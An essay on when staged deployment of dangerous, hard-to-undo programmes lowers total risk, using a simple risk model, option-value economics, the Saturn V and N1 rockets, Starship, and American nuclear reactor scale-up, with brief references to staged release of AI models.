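# Staged versus all-at-once deployment of high-stakes capabilities

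## What staging is, and when it lowers total risk

Staged deployment means carrying out a programme in steps of growing size, power or reach, with a decision between steps. All-at-once deployment takes the programme to full scale, or tests the complete system, in a single step. The choice comes up wherever a programme is dangerous and hard to undo, such as developing a moon rocket or a new class of nuclear reactor, giving people a drug that no human has taken, reforming a whole economy, or releasing a gene that spreads itself through a wild species. AI companies face the same choice each time they have a more capable model to train or release.

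People can often learn much of what a large failure would have shown them from a small one, with less harm, which is the usual argument for staging. But stages take time, and the delay can be dangerous in itself. Some faults also appear only at the last and largest step, and staging may then slightly delay a failure without preventing it.

A gate is the decision point between two stages, at which the people in charge can go on, change course or stop. A programme that grows gradually without gates is slow but not staged. An irreversible step is one whose effects nobody can undo, or can undo only after serious harm has happened. The definition mentions serious harm because time runs one way, so any loss is irreversible in some sense, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008).

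### What can be staged

A programme can grow in at least four respects: the power of the system, the number of people it reaches, the permissions it has, and the place where its makers test it. Operators of a new nuclear plant stage its power by raising output from a few per cent to full over several months. A phone company stages reach when it sends an update to one handset in a hundred. Learner drivers get permissions in stages, driving with an instructor before they may drive alone. An aircraft moves from wind tunnel to test flight to passenger service while its design stays much the same.

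A programme can be staged in one respect and all at once in another. The phone update may reach only one handset in a hundred, but on each of those it runs in full, with access to everything. A medical trial may enrol only a few volunteers and still give each of them a dangerous dose.

Staged release of an AI model means giving it first to a few users, or first in a weaker form, and widening access later. If the developer limits only the number of users, each of them still gets the model at full strength. OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for a different practice, releasing successively stronger systems so that developers and society can learn from each one. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, including for AI research, before or without public release. An internally deployed model reaches very few people but may have wide permissions.

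### How stages help, and how they fail

A small first release exposes fewer people to any fault. A fault that injures one user in a hundred will injure about ten people in a release to a thousand, and a hundred thousand in a release to ten million. Staging also lets the makers gather evidence before the next step, so they can repair the fault or give up. Other people get time to prepare, which can help even if the makers learn nothing from the stage. Hospitals can learn a drug's side effects, and software maintainers can close the holes that a new tool is good at finding. Stopping is also more realistic while the programme is small, because few people depend on it and little money has been spent.

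A smaller stage exposes fewer people to harm, but it is also less likely to reveal rare harms. If a drug harms one patient in a thousand, a trial with 300 people has only about a 26% chance of including anyone the drug harms, while a trial with 3,000 people has about a 95% chance.

Scale-dependent faults appear only when a system reaches a new size, power or setting, so a small trial will not reveal them however long it runs. London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that opened in 2000, hardly moved under a small group of walkers but swayed sideways once the crowd passed a critical number, because people fell into step with the movement and made it worse. Trials with ten, then twenty, then forty people would not have revealed this.

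Other harms are present from the start but not yet visible. The time between causing a harm and being able to see it is the detection delay. When this delay is longer than the gap between gates, each gate can open before the harm from the previous stage is visible. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) gives the example of the pesticide DDT, for which persuasive evidence of harm took about twenty-five years to build up. The evidence on lead and asbestos took even longer.

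A gate can also fail when someone sees the fault but the rollout continues anyway. This can happen because money has already been spent, a rival is close behind, or the rule never defined what result would be bad enough to justify stopping.

Finally, a mixed state, in which part of a change has happened and part has not, can be worse than either the old state or the new one. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, it could not try the new rule on one driver in ten, because drivers following different rules would have collided. It could hardly have gone region by region either, with traffic crossing every boundary. So the whole country changed together. At 4:50 a.m. on Sunday 3 September 1967, when most private traffic had been off the roads for hours, the remaining vehicles stopped, moved to the other side and waited. At five they set off on the right. Accidents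 fell for a while, probably because everyone was driving nervously, and then drifted back towards the old rate.

Sweden staged the preparation for its switch to driving on the right, but made the switch itself all at once. Parliament had decided on the change four years earlier, and a long public campaign followed, along with new signs, rebuilt junctions and temporary low speed limits. Where the main danger is having the old and new systems in use at the same time, staging the preparation is probably the most that staging can offer.

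### A model of the trade

How much do these failures matter when they occur together? The model below is an illustration with arbitrary numbers, and comes from no source.

Suppose that a programme has a serious fault with probability p. A share q of such faults shows only at full scale. Before going to full scale the programme passes through n trial stages, and each stage has probability c of revealing any other fault and leading to a harmless stop. Each stage also adds a background risk h, the danger that comes from delay itself. Then:

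Total risk = 1 − (1 − p[q + (1−q)(1−c)^n])(1−h)^n

The term in square brackets is the probability that an existing fault reaches full scale, either because it is scale-dependent (probability q) or because it is an ordinary fault that all n trials miss (probability (1−q)(1−c)^n). Multiplying by p gives the probability of failure at full scale. The last factor, (1−h)^n, is the probability of getting through the delays unharmed.

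Let p be 10%, so all-at-once deployment fails one time in ten. Let each trial catch half the ordinary faults (c = 0.5), and let each stage add 1% in background risk. The total risk is then as follows.

| Share of faults that show only at full scale (q) | 1 trial stage | 2 stages | 3 stages | 5 stages | 10 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 5.2% | 9.6% |
| 0.5 | 8.4% | 8.1% | 8.4% | 9.8% | 14.1% |
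| 0.8 | 9.9% | 10.3% | 11.0% | 12.6% | 16.8% |

With three stages and no scale-dependent faults, staging cuts the risk by more than half. If half the faults are scale-dependent, most of that reduction disappears, and if 80% are, staged deployment is slightly riskier than all-at-once deployment. With three stages, the two are equally risky when the scale-dependent share of faults, q, is about 0.69.

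Even in the top row, where a trial could catch every fault, the total risk is lowest at three stages and then rises, because a fourth trial finds little that the first three missed and takes as long as each of them did. If half the faults are scale-dependent, three stages no longer lower the total risk once the background risk exceeds about 1.6% a stage.

If c is zero, meaning the trials reveal nothing or nobody acts on them, three stages give a total risk of about 12.7%. The programme fails as often as it would with all-at-once deployment, only later, and it also runs the risks of delay.

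The formula overstates the benefit of staging because it treats the trials as independent, so that a fault the first trial misses has a fresh chance of showing up in the second. Real trials often miss the same faults. If half of the ordinary faults show up at the first trial and the other half never show up before full scale, three stages give a risk of about 7.8%, compared with 4.2% for independent trials, and a single stage would do better than three.

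In other ways the formula overstates the risk of staging. It counts every failure as equally bad, though a failure at a small stage usually hurts fewer people, and it leaves out the preparations that outsiders make in the meantime. It also counts the full delay even when a programme stops early. Separately, it omits the programme's benefits, so stopping a harmless programme counts as no loss, even if patients are waiting for the drug.

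Most real arguments about staging are about these numbers. Long detection delays and gates that nobody will close lower c. A dangerous mixed state raises h, as does a rival who will go ahead without any precautions, or a disease that kills people while the trials run. In his model of when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, the philosopher Nick Bostrom weighs this kind of harm from delay against the safety that waiting buys.

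### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists worked out the value of the model's harmless stop in the 1970s, while studying projects that damage the environment. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs justifies some restriction on a project in important cases. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

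A small example shows why. It uses the set-up from *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, with rounder numbers. An owner can clear a forest for crops now, clear it in a later period, or keep it, and cleared forest does not come back. Crops are certain to be worth 100 in each period. The standing forest is worth 60 now. Later it will be worth either 200 or 20, with even chances, depending on whether its plants turn out to hold something valuable.

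Clearing the forest now brings 200. Keeping it forever brings 60 in the first period and an average of 110 after that, for a total of 170. The owner can also keep the forest for now, find out what it is worth, and then choose. If the value is high, the owner keeps the forest and gets 200; if it is low, the owner clears it and gets 100 from crops. That averages 150, and the first period's 60 brings the total to 210. Waiting is therefore better than clearing now, even though clearing now is better than keeping the forest forever.

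Fisher, one of the originators of this result, restates it in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). Someone who will learn before choosing gets the average of the best outcomes, here 150, while someone who must choose beforehand gets the best of the averages, here 110. The first number can never be smaller than the second, and this does not depend on any dislike of risk. The gap of 40 is the value of the information to an owner who has kept the choice open. Some economists call that gap the quasi-option value. The OECD prefers to use the term for the net gain over the best immediate decision, which is only 10 because waiting also means giving up a harvest.

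The gain from waiting depends entirely on learning. An owner who waits and learns nothing ends up with 170, 30 less than from clearing on the first day. As Fisher puts it, postponing the decision gains nothing if no information comes with the delay, which is the same result as c = 0.

Unlike waiting, a stage itself produces some of the information. Clearing one hectare of a hundred shows what the soil will yield but reveals little about the medical value of the plants on the other ninety-nine. A stage is therefore most useful when it provides information about what is actually uncertain.

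The economists' argument has limits, some of which particularly affect staging. The original proofs cover all-or-nothing choices, and the case for holding back is less general when one can choose how much to do, as staging allows. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that this case holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The OECD cites work on tropical forest in Costa Rica in which the option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as the forest's value to the rest of the world.

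Acting and waiting can both be irreversible. Money spent on cutting carbon emissions can't be recovered if the danger turns out to be small, which seems to favour waiting, but the warming that occurs during the wait can't be reversed either. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), also by Sunstein, draws a practical rule from the option idea: regulators who do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay something now for the ability to prevent it later, though how much is a separate question. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Gérard Roland have applied similar reasoning to the reform of whole economies, where the option is to turn back.

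### Control while it is still cheap

The forest owner can clear the trees as easily in the second period as in the first, or still leave them standing. Technologies are seldom as easy to control later as they were at first. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem now known as Collingridge's dilemma. Early on, when people could still control a technology, they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells the example of the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the smog or the lead in the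 petrol. Later everyone could see the problems, but other technologies had grown up around the car, so changing one meant changing many.

The dilemma undermines the model's assumption that each trial has the same chance of leading to a stop. That chance is the product of two others, the chance of seeing the fault and the chance of acting on it. Suppose that over three stages the chance of seeing a fault rises from 20% to 50% to 80%, while the chance that anyone will stop the programme falls from 90% to 50% to 20%. The stages then catch 18%, 25% and 16% of the faults that reach them, because no stage has a high chance of both. Even without scale-dependent faults, the total risk comes to about 8%, nearly twice the earlier figure of 4.2%.

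Collingridge gave up on prediction and instead recommended decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and fix it at little cost. The warning signs that a decision would be hard to correct were long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Collingridge found them in prefabricated tower blocks, nuclear power, big irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. The size of each stage therefore matters as much as the number of stages. A sequence of four enormous plants, each of which takes ten years to build, has gates in it, but hardly anyone could use them.

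Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money and time, and that nobody can say early in a technology's development how much of that ability is worth paying for. If 1908 was too soon to predict air pollution, it was also too soon to work out the cost of monitoring it. The fact that mistakes will happen does not show that they will be bad enough to justify the expense. When a problem is pressing, as in Croy's examples of the race to the moon and the search for a cure for AIDS, it can be just as reasonable to go ahead less flexibly. This objection seems right, and it applies to staging generally. Without some estimate of how likely a fault is, how visible it will be and how much harm delay would do, the advice to go in stages rests on habit, though the habit is often a good one.

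People are seldom completely ignorant of a new technology's risks. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article covering some forty years of regulation, finds that rich democracies have controlled many technological risks quite well despite the dilemma. In one large group of cases, the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar. A new engine, for example, still emits gases whose effects chemists already know. In another group, which includes civil aviation and nuclear power, the systems are complex and serious failures are so rare that people learn little from experience. But a small number of competent operators run these systems, and engineers can build in several layers of protection. Knowledge from outside the programme can therefore provide some of what developers would otherwise have to learn from trial stages. The article cautions that regulation in the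 first group tends to arrive late and then catch up, which counts as success only if the environment does not suddenly collapse in the meantime.

### Trial and error, and errors that last

Around 1980, people debated what follows if mistakes cannot be undone, with nuclear power as the main example. That debate is still the best introduction to the disagreement about staging.

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error, in which people take small risks, find out what goes wrong, and so avoid or reduce the large ones. A society that demands proof of safety before any trial gives up this knowledge and any good the new thing would have done. Since almost any chemical might do some harm at some dose, a strict enough rule would forbid every new one. Wildavsky held to this view in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter written days after the accident at the Three Mile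 Island reactor in Pennsylvania, arguing that mistakes and accidents show that risk is part of life. *Searching for Safety* calls his preferred strategy resilience, which means learning from error how to recover in better shape.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin objected that trial and error suits only special conditions, which new technologies often fail to meet. There must be good reason to expect small errors, and people must be able to recognise and correct them at once. Goodin argued that nuclear power meets neither condition, because the physics that permits a small accident also permits a large one, and the effects of leaking radiation may stay hidden until it is too late to change the policy.

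Morone and Woodhouse found much the same difficulties when they studied environmental regulation. Some trials cover the whole globe and so involve billions of people. Some consequences, such as poisoned groundwater, last for centuries. Feedback comes late, and there are too many things to watch. More than sixty thousand chemicals were in commercial use in the United States when Morone and Woodhouse wrote.

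The two sides are closer than their tone suggests. Even before Three Mile Island, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, allowed that where the slightest error could spread through a system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. *Searching for Safety* also accepts that society should sometimes act to prevent large-scale harm. The two sides still disagree about how often people can tell beforehand which kind of error is coming. Wildavsky thought that people are bad at this and would waste their caution on the wrong dangers. Goodin thought that with some technologies it is clear enough from the start that a huge and lasting error is possible.

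On logic alone, I think Goodin has the stronger argument about irreversible steps, because a lesson is useless to people who cannot act on it. But this objection does not favour all-at-once deployment, which is also a trial, with the largest possible error. If Goodin is right about a given technology, the choice is between not deploying it and finding a way to learn about it without including everyone in the experiment.

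Morone and Woodhouse found American regulators doing something like the latter. The two had expected a botched record but concluded that the process was surprisingly intelligent, if incomplete. Regulators put up protections against the worst outcomes, leaned towards caution (though not always far enough), and tested wherever they could instead of waiting to learn from experience. By 1988, thousands of recombinant DNA experiments, which splice genes from one organism into another, had caused no known harm to health. Some observers were still uneasy because the work was about to move from small laboratory batches to industrial vats, and from the laboratory into the open.

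## Saturn V and the N1: testing a whole rocket at once

A large rocket is a stack of smaller ones, called stages. The lowest lifts the whole stack, then drops away when its fuel runs out, and the next takes over. Engineers traditionally tested such rockets in steps, flying the first stage with dead weight on top, adding a live second stage once the first had worked, and continuing upwards. In the autumn of 1963 NASA abandoned this practice for the Saturn V, the three-stage rocket that was to take astronauts to the Moon, and decided to fly it complete from its first launch, which it called all-up testing. Soviet engineers also flew their Moon rocket, the N1, complete from the start. The Saturn V never blew up in thirteen flights, while all four N1 flights failed before the first stage separated.

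### Mueller's teletype

George Mueller took charge of NASA's crewed spaceflight on 3 September 1963 and inherited a step-by-step plan. The first Saturn V would fly in March 1966 with only its first stage live, the next would fly in July with two live stages, and no crew would go up before the seventh flight. Wernher von Braun, whose team in Huntsville, Alabama, designed the rocket, recalled even more cautious expectations in *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, with at least ten flights without a crew and a landing on perhaps the seventeenth flight.

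NASA was short of time and money. President Kennedy had promised a moon landing before 1970, and Congress wanted to cut NASA's budget request from $5.75 billion to below $5 billion. Testing the rocket one stage at a time would have taken four launches, an extra year of preparation and analysis, and hundreds of millions of dollars.

Mueller ordered the change in *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (1963), a memo dated 31 October. The first Saturn V was to fly with every stage live and a complete spacecraft. Planners were to assume two successful uncrewed flights before a crewed one, so astronauts might fly on the third. The official schedule still put the first crew on the seventh flight, which left room for four more tests if the early ones went badly.

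Von Braun's senior staff were appalled. Their team had fired dozens of V-2 missiles before that weapon entered service, and many of them remembered how often the early Redstone and Jupiter missiles had failed. One engineer could not recall anyone who thought the idea would work. Arthur Rudolph, who managed the Saturn V, showed Mueller a pair of scale models and explained that the solid-fuelled Minuteman missile, which Mueller had worked on, was much simpler than a giant liquid-fuelled rocket, but Mueller replied, "So what?"

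Mueller also argued that a test rocket with water in place of its upper stages would have bent and flown differently from the real one. It would have been much shorter, because liquid hydrogen, the fuel of the upper stages, needs far larger tanks than the same weight of water. Engineers could have filled the dummy stages with hydrogen to keep the shape right, but then they might as well have burned it. So the early steps of the old plan could not have revealed any fault that depended on the shape of the complete rocket.

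The Huntsville team had made only one major change between flights, as a rule, presumably so that a failure would have an obvious cause. Mueller gave up that advantage, and NASA recovered some of it with in-flight measurements. *Apollo 4*, an account of the first flight, puts the number planned at 4,098. Von Braun backed Mueller within about a week, asked for a fallback plan, and kept quiet about any remaining doubts until the rocket had flown. Dieter Grau, who ran quality control at Huntsville, later observed that neither Mueller nor his opponents could guarantee the outcome.

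### Four years on the ground

Four years passed between the teletype and the first launch, and NASA spent much of that time testing. Engineers in Huntsville built a stand that could hold down the first stage while its five engines ran at full thrust, and NASA fired each first stage as a unit before it flew. The engines ran for an average of 650 seconds each on the ground before burning for about 150 seconds in flight. Engineers also tested parts under somewhat harsher conditions than they expected in flight, and used a simulator to run the main systems of all three stages together.

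These tests revealed many problems. In March 1967 managers had a list of 1,200 problems with the first rocket and planned to clear eighty a day. In June engineers found about eighty flawed welds in a second stage still in California, then similar flaws in the second stage already stacked at Cape Kennedy, and had to take the rocket apart again. The countdown rehearsal took three weeks instead of one. Valves on the first stage opened all at once instead of in order, and moisture shorted cables on the third stage. Work on the ground was also dangerous. In January 1967 a fire in an Apollo spacecraft killed three astronauts during a rehearsal on the launch pad.

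Mueller's approach was also less of a leap than it looked, because some of the testing had already happened on smaller rockets. The Saturn I had been tested step by step, with only the first stage live on its first four flights. Officials had expected half of its ten launches to fail, according to the foreword to Bilstein's *Stages to Saturn* (1980), but none did. The Saturn V's third stage had already flown on another predecessor, the Saturn IB, so only the two lower stages were new to flight.

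### Two flights, then a crew

The first Saturn V lifted off on 9 November 1967, and almost everything worked. Its third stage restarted in orbit, which engineers had thought especially difficult, and the spacecraft reentered the atmosphere intact. In the firing room, von Braun admitted to Rudolph that he had never thought such a flawless first flight possible.

The next flight, on 4 April 1968, went much worse. Towards the end of the first stage's burn, the whole rocket shook lengthwise about five times a second, which engineers call pogo. Then one of the second stage's five engines failed. The automatic shutdown closed that engine's fuel valve but sent the signal for its oxygen valve to a healthy engine next to it, which stopped as well. The other three burned for longer and the rocket reached a lopsided orbit, where the third stage failed to restart.

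Investigators traced both engine failures to a thin fuel line feeding the igniter, which had a flexible, accordion-like section inside a metal braid. They ran the line on the ground at higher pressures, flow rates and vibration than any flight would produce, and it held. Then they tested eight lines in a vacuum chamber, and all eight broke within 100 seconds. On the ground, the cold hydrogen had liquefied the air around the line, and the liquid collected under the braid and damped the vibration, which could not happen in space. This scale-dependent fault had therefore stayed hidden in all the ground firings, and the first flight had not exposed it either.

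Mueller's original rule required two successful flights before a crew went up, so the next flight should not have carried one. Robert Gilruth, who ran the spacecraft centre in Houston, had argued in 1967 for a third flight without a crew. But the lunar module, the craft that would land, was running late, and the end of the decade was little more than a year away. In August 1968 George Low, the spacecraft manager in Houston, proposed sending a crew round the Moon without the lunar module, which also meant skipping a planned test in Earth orbit. NASA's acting head approved the plan on 18 November. Apollo 8 left for the Moon on 21 December, and its Saturn V worked without problems.

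The decision rested on evidence as well as haste. Engineers had reproduced the engine fault, removed the flexible section and tested the new lines in ground firings. Grau asked for one more complete check of the rocket and found many small mistakes. Von Braun also said that a crew on the April flight would have come home safely. The cure for pogo, which used helium to cushion the oxygen lines, was less certain. Pogo arises when the engines pulse at the same frequency as the natural vibration of the whole rocket, which changes as the tanks empty. A stage bolted to a stand does not vibrate like a rocket in flight, so the cure had its first full test with three people on board.

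### The N1

The N1 had thirty engines in its first stage, partly because Sergei Korolev, the designer behind the first satellite and the first human spaceflight, quarrelled with Valentin Glushko, the leading Soviet builder of rocket engines. Korolev wanted to burn kerosene with liquid oxygen, but Glushko insisted on other propellants, and the two eventually stopped speaking (Siddiqi, 2014, *Fighting Each Other*). Korolev turned instead to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose design bureau had no experience of liquid-fuelled rocket engines. Kuznetsov's engines were much smaller than the Saturn V's. The design began with twenty-four of them, and in 1964 the designers added six more in the middle because the planned Moon craft had grown too heavy.

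Nobody fired the N1's thirty first-stage engines together before launch, because there was no stand for the whole stage. The smaller upper stages could use existing stands. Boris Chertok, one of Korolev's deputies, describes the argument over building a first-stage stand in *Rockets and People* (2011). Leonid Voskresensky, the head of testing, refused to work on the N1 without one. He estimated that it would cost about 100 million roubles, take three or four years and allow no tests before 1968. Korolev told Chertok in December 1964 that they had no right to raise the matter if they wanted the rocket at all. The N1 did not fly until February 1969, so on Voskresensky's estimate the stand might have caused little delay.

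Engineers could not have test-fired the engines that flew in any case, because some of the valves were operated by small explosive charges and worked only once. Instead, the factory delivered engines in batches of six and fired two from each batch. If both ran well, the other four went onto the rocket without being fired. When a batch contains one bad engine, this check misses it two times out of three.

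The first N1 flew for 69 seconds on 21 February 1969. Fire broke out among the engines and damaged the wiring, and the control system shut down the engines. On 3 July an oxygen pump exploded in one engine at lift-off, and the rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad. The next N1 launched on 27 June 1971. Its engines kept running, but the exhaust from all thirty produced a twisting force that the designers had not foreseen and the steering nozzles could not counter. The rocket rolled out of control and was lost within a minute.

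Engineers then fitted four small steering engines, a fire-suppression system and better shielding for the cables. On 23 November 1972 the fourth N1 flew steadily for 107 seconds, until engine 4 exploded seven seconds before the first stage was due to shut down. According to the reconstruction of the inquiry in RussianSpaceWeb's *Failed swan song of the Soviet Moon rocket*, data stopped arriving from engine 4 and then, 0.03 seconds later, from an engine on the far side of the rocket, about 14 metres away. The N1's safety system for shutting down a failing engine needed 0.04 to 0.05 seconds to act. Chertok had warned Korolev in 1964 that it could do nothing about an engine that exploded faster than that.

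Most of the investigators blamed the oxygen pump. Kuznetsov blamed the abrupt shutdown of the six central engines twelve seconds earlier, which could have sent a shock through the propellant pipes. He walked out of the final meeting. The investigators rejected his theory but still asked for a review of the shutdown sequence and for welded pipes on the next rocket. That rocket never flew, because the Soviet Union abandoned the N1 in 1974.

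### Why one worked and the other did not

All-up testing is a poor explanation for the N1's failures, because all four happened in the first stage, before any upper stage had lit. Under NASA's older stage-by-stage method, the N1's first stage would have flown with dummy upper stages and failed in much the same way. That would have spared some expensive upper stages and spacecraft, but it would not have saved the programme.

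Ground testing explains more. A full-length firing of the whole first stage would probably have exposed the 1969 fire, and firing a stage several times would have had a good chance of showing that the pumps were prone to explode. A full firing would also have tested both the pumps and the sudden shutdown, so it hardly matters here whether Kuznetsov or the majority was right about the last launch. It is less clear that a firing would have revealed the cause of the 1971 roll, because a test stand deflects the exhaust and might have hidden the twisting force, much as air hid the weakness in the Saturn's fuel lines.

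The usual rival explanation is lack of money, but the two explanations partly overlap, since lack of money was a main reason there was no test stand. Chertok records a meeting in January 1969, less than a month before the first launch, at which Korolev's successor Vasily Mishin complained that the year's budget still included nothing for building test facilities. But Korolev had also chosen to do without the stand, over the objections of people who understood the risk, and few of those involved believed in the deadlines that made the choice look necessary.

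Engine design mattered too. If each engine has a 99% chance of working, five will all work about 95% of the time and thirty only about 74%. The N1 could fly with a few engines shut down, but an exploding pump knocked out the engines around it. A rocket with that many engines can still work, as the booster of SpaceX's Starship has thirty-three and has flown many times.

Luck cannot account for the whole difference. The N1 was destroyed on all four of its flights, while the Saturn V flew thirteen times without such a loss. If the four losses had fallen at random among the seventeen flights, the chance of all of them landing on the N1 would be one in 2,380. Luck may well have decided smaller matters, such as whether the second Saturn V reached orbit after losing two engines. Thirteen flights without an explosion are compatible with a true risk of one in ten, or even one in six, so they do not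 prove that the Saturn V was as safe as its builders calculated. The two programmes also differed in so many ways that nobody can say how much of the gap came from ground testing alone.

### Starship

Starship is a more recent attempt to learn by flying complete rockets. SpaceX has launched it fifteen times without a crew since 2023 and had spent more than $15 billion on its development by May 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *SpaceX's upgraded Starship V3 completes debut test flight from Texas* (2026). Some early flights ended in explosions. Universe Today's *SpaceX's Next-Gen Starship Passes Its First Flight Test Despite Snags* reports that when engines failed on the twelfth flight, the first of a redesigned version, a company commentator said the purpose was to find the rocket's limits.

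SpaceX flew all of Starship's hardware at once but was more gradual about where it sent the rocket. The first thirteen flights stayed short of orbit so that a dead spacecraft would fall back by itself within the hour. The fourteenth, on 28 September 2026, was the first to reach orbit. It lost one engine on each stage and returned early, after nearly two orbits (Boyle, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*).

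The fifteenth flight, on 13 November, also began on a path that would have ended safely in the ocean, and controllers checked the upper stage before committing it to orbit. CBS News' *SpaceX launches milestone Starship flight to demonstrate full reusability of orbit-class rocket* reports that a technical problem sent the booster into the Gulf of Mexico instead of back to its tower, where SpaceX had caught boosters on three earlier flights. The upper stage returned on 14 November and became the first to be caught by the tower, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026).

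SpaceX has learned a good deal from repeated failure, but slowly and with setbacks, and a major redesign brings back some of the risk that earlier flights had removed. The N1's engineers were learning in the same way, and their fixes for the roll and the fires seem to have worked on the fourth flight. But learning this way requires a programme that can withstand repeated failures, and the N1 had only four launches in nearly four years. Each failure destroyed a complete Moon rocket, and one also destroyed the launch pad.

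A test without a crew can still do harm. In early 2025 two Starship upper stages broke up in flight, and airliners had to avoid the falling debris. NASA is paying SpaceX to land astronauts on the Moon with Starship, and once they are aboard, a failure could kill them. Starship has flown fifteen times without carrying anyone, whereas the Saturn V carried a crew on its third flight.

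## American nuclear reactors, 1957–1979: building bigger before the last size had run

American electricity companies scaled up nuclear power in stages, from a 60-megawatt plant in 1957, which could supply a city of 100,000 people at the time, to plants of about 1,100 megawatts in the early 1970s. But they ordered each new size before anyone had run the previous one, so most of the lessons came too late to affect the orders.

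### From 60 megawatts to 1,100

The first stages worked much as they should have. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began helping to fund small reactors of several designs. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) recounts that a design using sodium and graphite and another using organic liquids had so much trouble at small size that the Commission gave up on both by 1964. Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool a uranium core, proved dependable.

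Most of the outputs and opening years below come from Spinrad's *Scaling and Learning in Nuclear Energy* (1980), though other accounts differ on some plants.

| Plant | Announced or ordered | Began operating | Output (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shippingport | 1954 | 1957 | 60 |
| Dresden 1 | 1955 | 1960 | 200 |
| Yankee Rowe | 1955 | 1961 | 175 |
| Indian Point 1 | 1955 | 1962 | 163 or 265 |
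| Connecticut Yankee | December 1962 | 1968 | 575 |
| San Onofre 1 | January 1963 | 1967 | 436 |
| Oyster Creek | December 1963 | 1969 | 515 to 620 |
| First plants of the 1,100-megawatt class | by 1967 | 1973–74 | about 1,100 |

Montgomery and Quirk (1978), in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, count 52 reactor orders in 1966 and 1967, totaling about 41,000 megawatts, when all the commercial reactors in the country together produced about 1,000 megawatts. Between the order for Oyster Creek and its first year of operation, the Commission issued construction permits for 38 larger units, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts. The writer James Jasper, quoted in Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*, observed that from 1962 to 1972 every operating plant was smaller than the smallest one on order.

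The licensing process allowed this. The Commission could grant a construction permit without a final design, as long as the applicant gave "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run safely. Officials knew that this was debatable, but they saw no other way to develop nuclear power quickly. The Commission granted the operating licence only once the plant was finished, when the utility had already spent most of the money.

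### Why nobody waited

In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build Oyster Creek, in New Jersey, for a fixed price of $66 million. This was called a turnkey contract, because the buyer would only have to turn the key. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) says General Electric expected to lose money on the plant and hoped that it would stimulate the market. The price came to about $132 per kilowatt, within the $110 to $160 range for coal plants, and nuclear fuel was cheaper than coal. Westinghouse, the other leading manufacturer, responded with similar offers. Utilities bought thirteen plants on these terms before General Electric stopped offering them in June 1966. The two manufacturers lost about a billion dollars in total, though Montgomery and Quirk call the estimate an educated guess.

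Utilities then ordered dozens of plants without a fixed price, assuming they would cost about the same. In early 1967 they expected the plants ordered this way in 1966 to cost $122 per kilowatt, slightly less than the turnkey price. But nobody had yet finished a plant of that size, so the turnkey price was not evidence of what one cost to build. The manufacturers may have known little more than their customers. Montgomery and Quirk point out that the main causes of the overruns, including a jump in labour costs from 1967, appeared only after the turnkey offers had ended.

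Engineers also expected larger plants to cost less per unit of output. The cost of a vessel or building depends mostly on its surface area, while its capacity depends on its volume, so cost should rise with output to the power of two-thirds. A plant five times as large would then cost about three times as much, or about 40% less per kilowatt. Makers of coal plants had been enlarging their designs on this principle since the early 1950s, with good results until the mid-1960s. By the end of the decade it was failing for coal too, and one executive complained that the huge new units did not run like the old ones.

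Other pressures favoured speed and size. Demand for electricity was doubling about every ten years, and utilities had begun linking their networks, which let them sell a large plant's spare power to their neighbours. Coal was under attack for polluting the air. General Electric and Westinghouse were competing for the market, and two more manufacturers soon joined them. A utility that wanted evidence from Oyster Creek would have had to wait six years while its neighbours ordered reactors. About 45 utilities had ordered or built reactors by the time that plant opened. Half of the utilities that built nuclear plants built only one reactor, so they could not apply what they had learned to a second.

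### What the plants cost

The next table shows costs per kilowatt, excluding interest and adjusted for inflation, for plants begun between 1966 and 1975. The figures come from a 1986 government analysis that Gillespie and colleagues reproduce. They leave out some of the slowest plants, still unfinished at the time, so they probably understate the final costs of the later groups.

| Construction began | Plants | Estimate at the start | Estimate when half built | Final cost |
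|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $298 | $414 | $623 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | $361 | $552 | $1,062 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | $404 | $683 | $1,407 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $594 | $824 | $1,891 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $615 | $1,132 | $2,346 |

Builders who began in 1974 and 1975 expected to pay $615, almost exactly what plants begun eight years earlier had ended up costing. Their own plants ended up costing nearly four times as much. Even when plants were half finished, their builders' estimates included only 18% to 36% of the eventual overrun, so a utility that judged costs by a neighbour's half-built reactor would have missed most of it.

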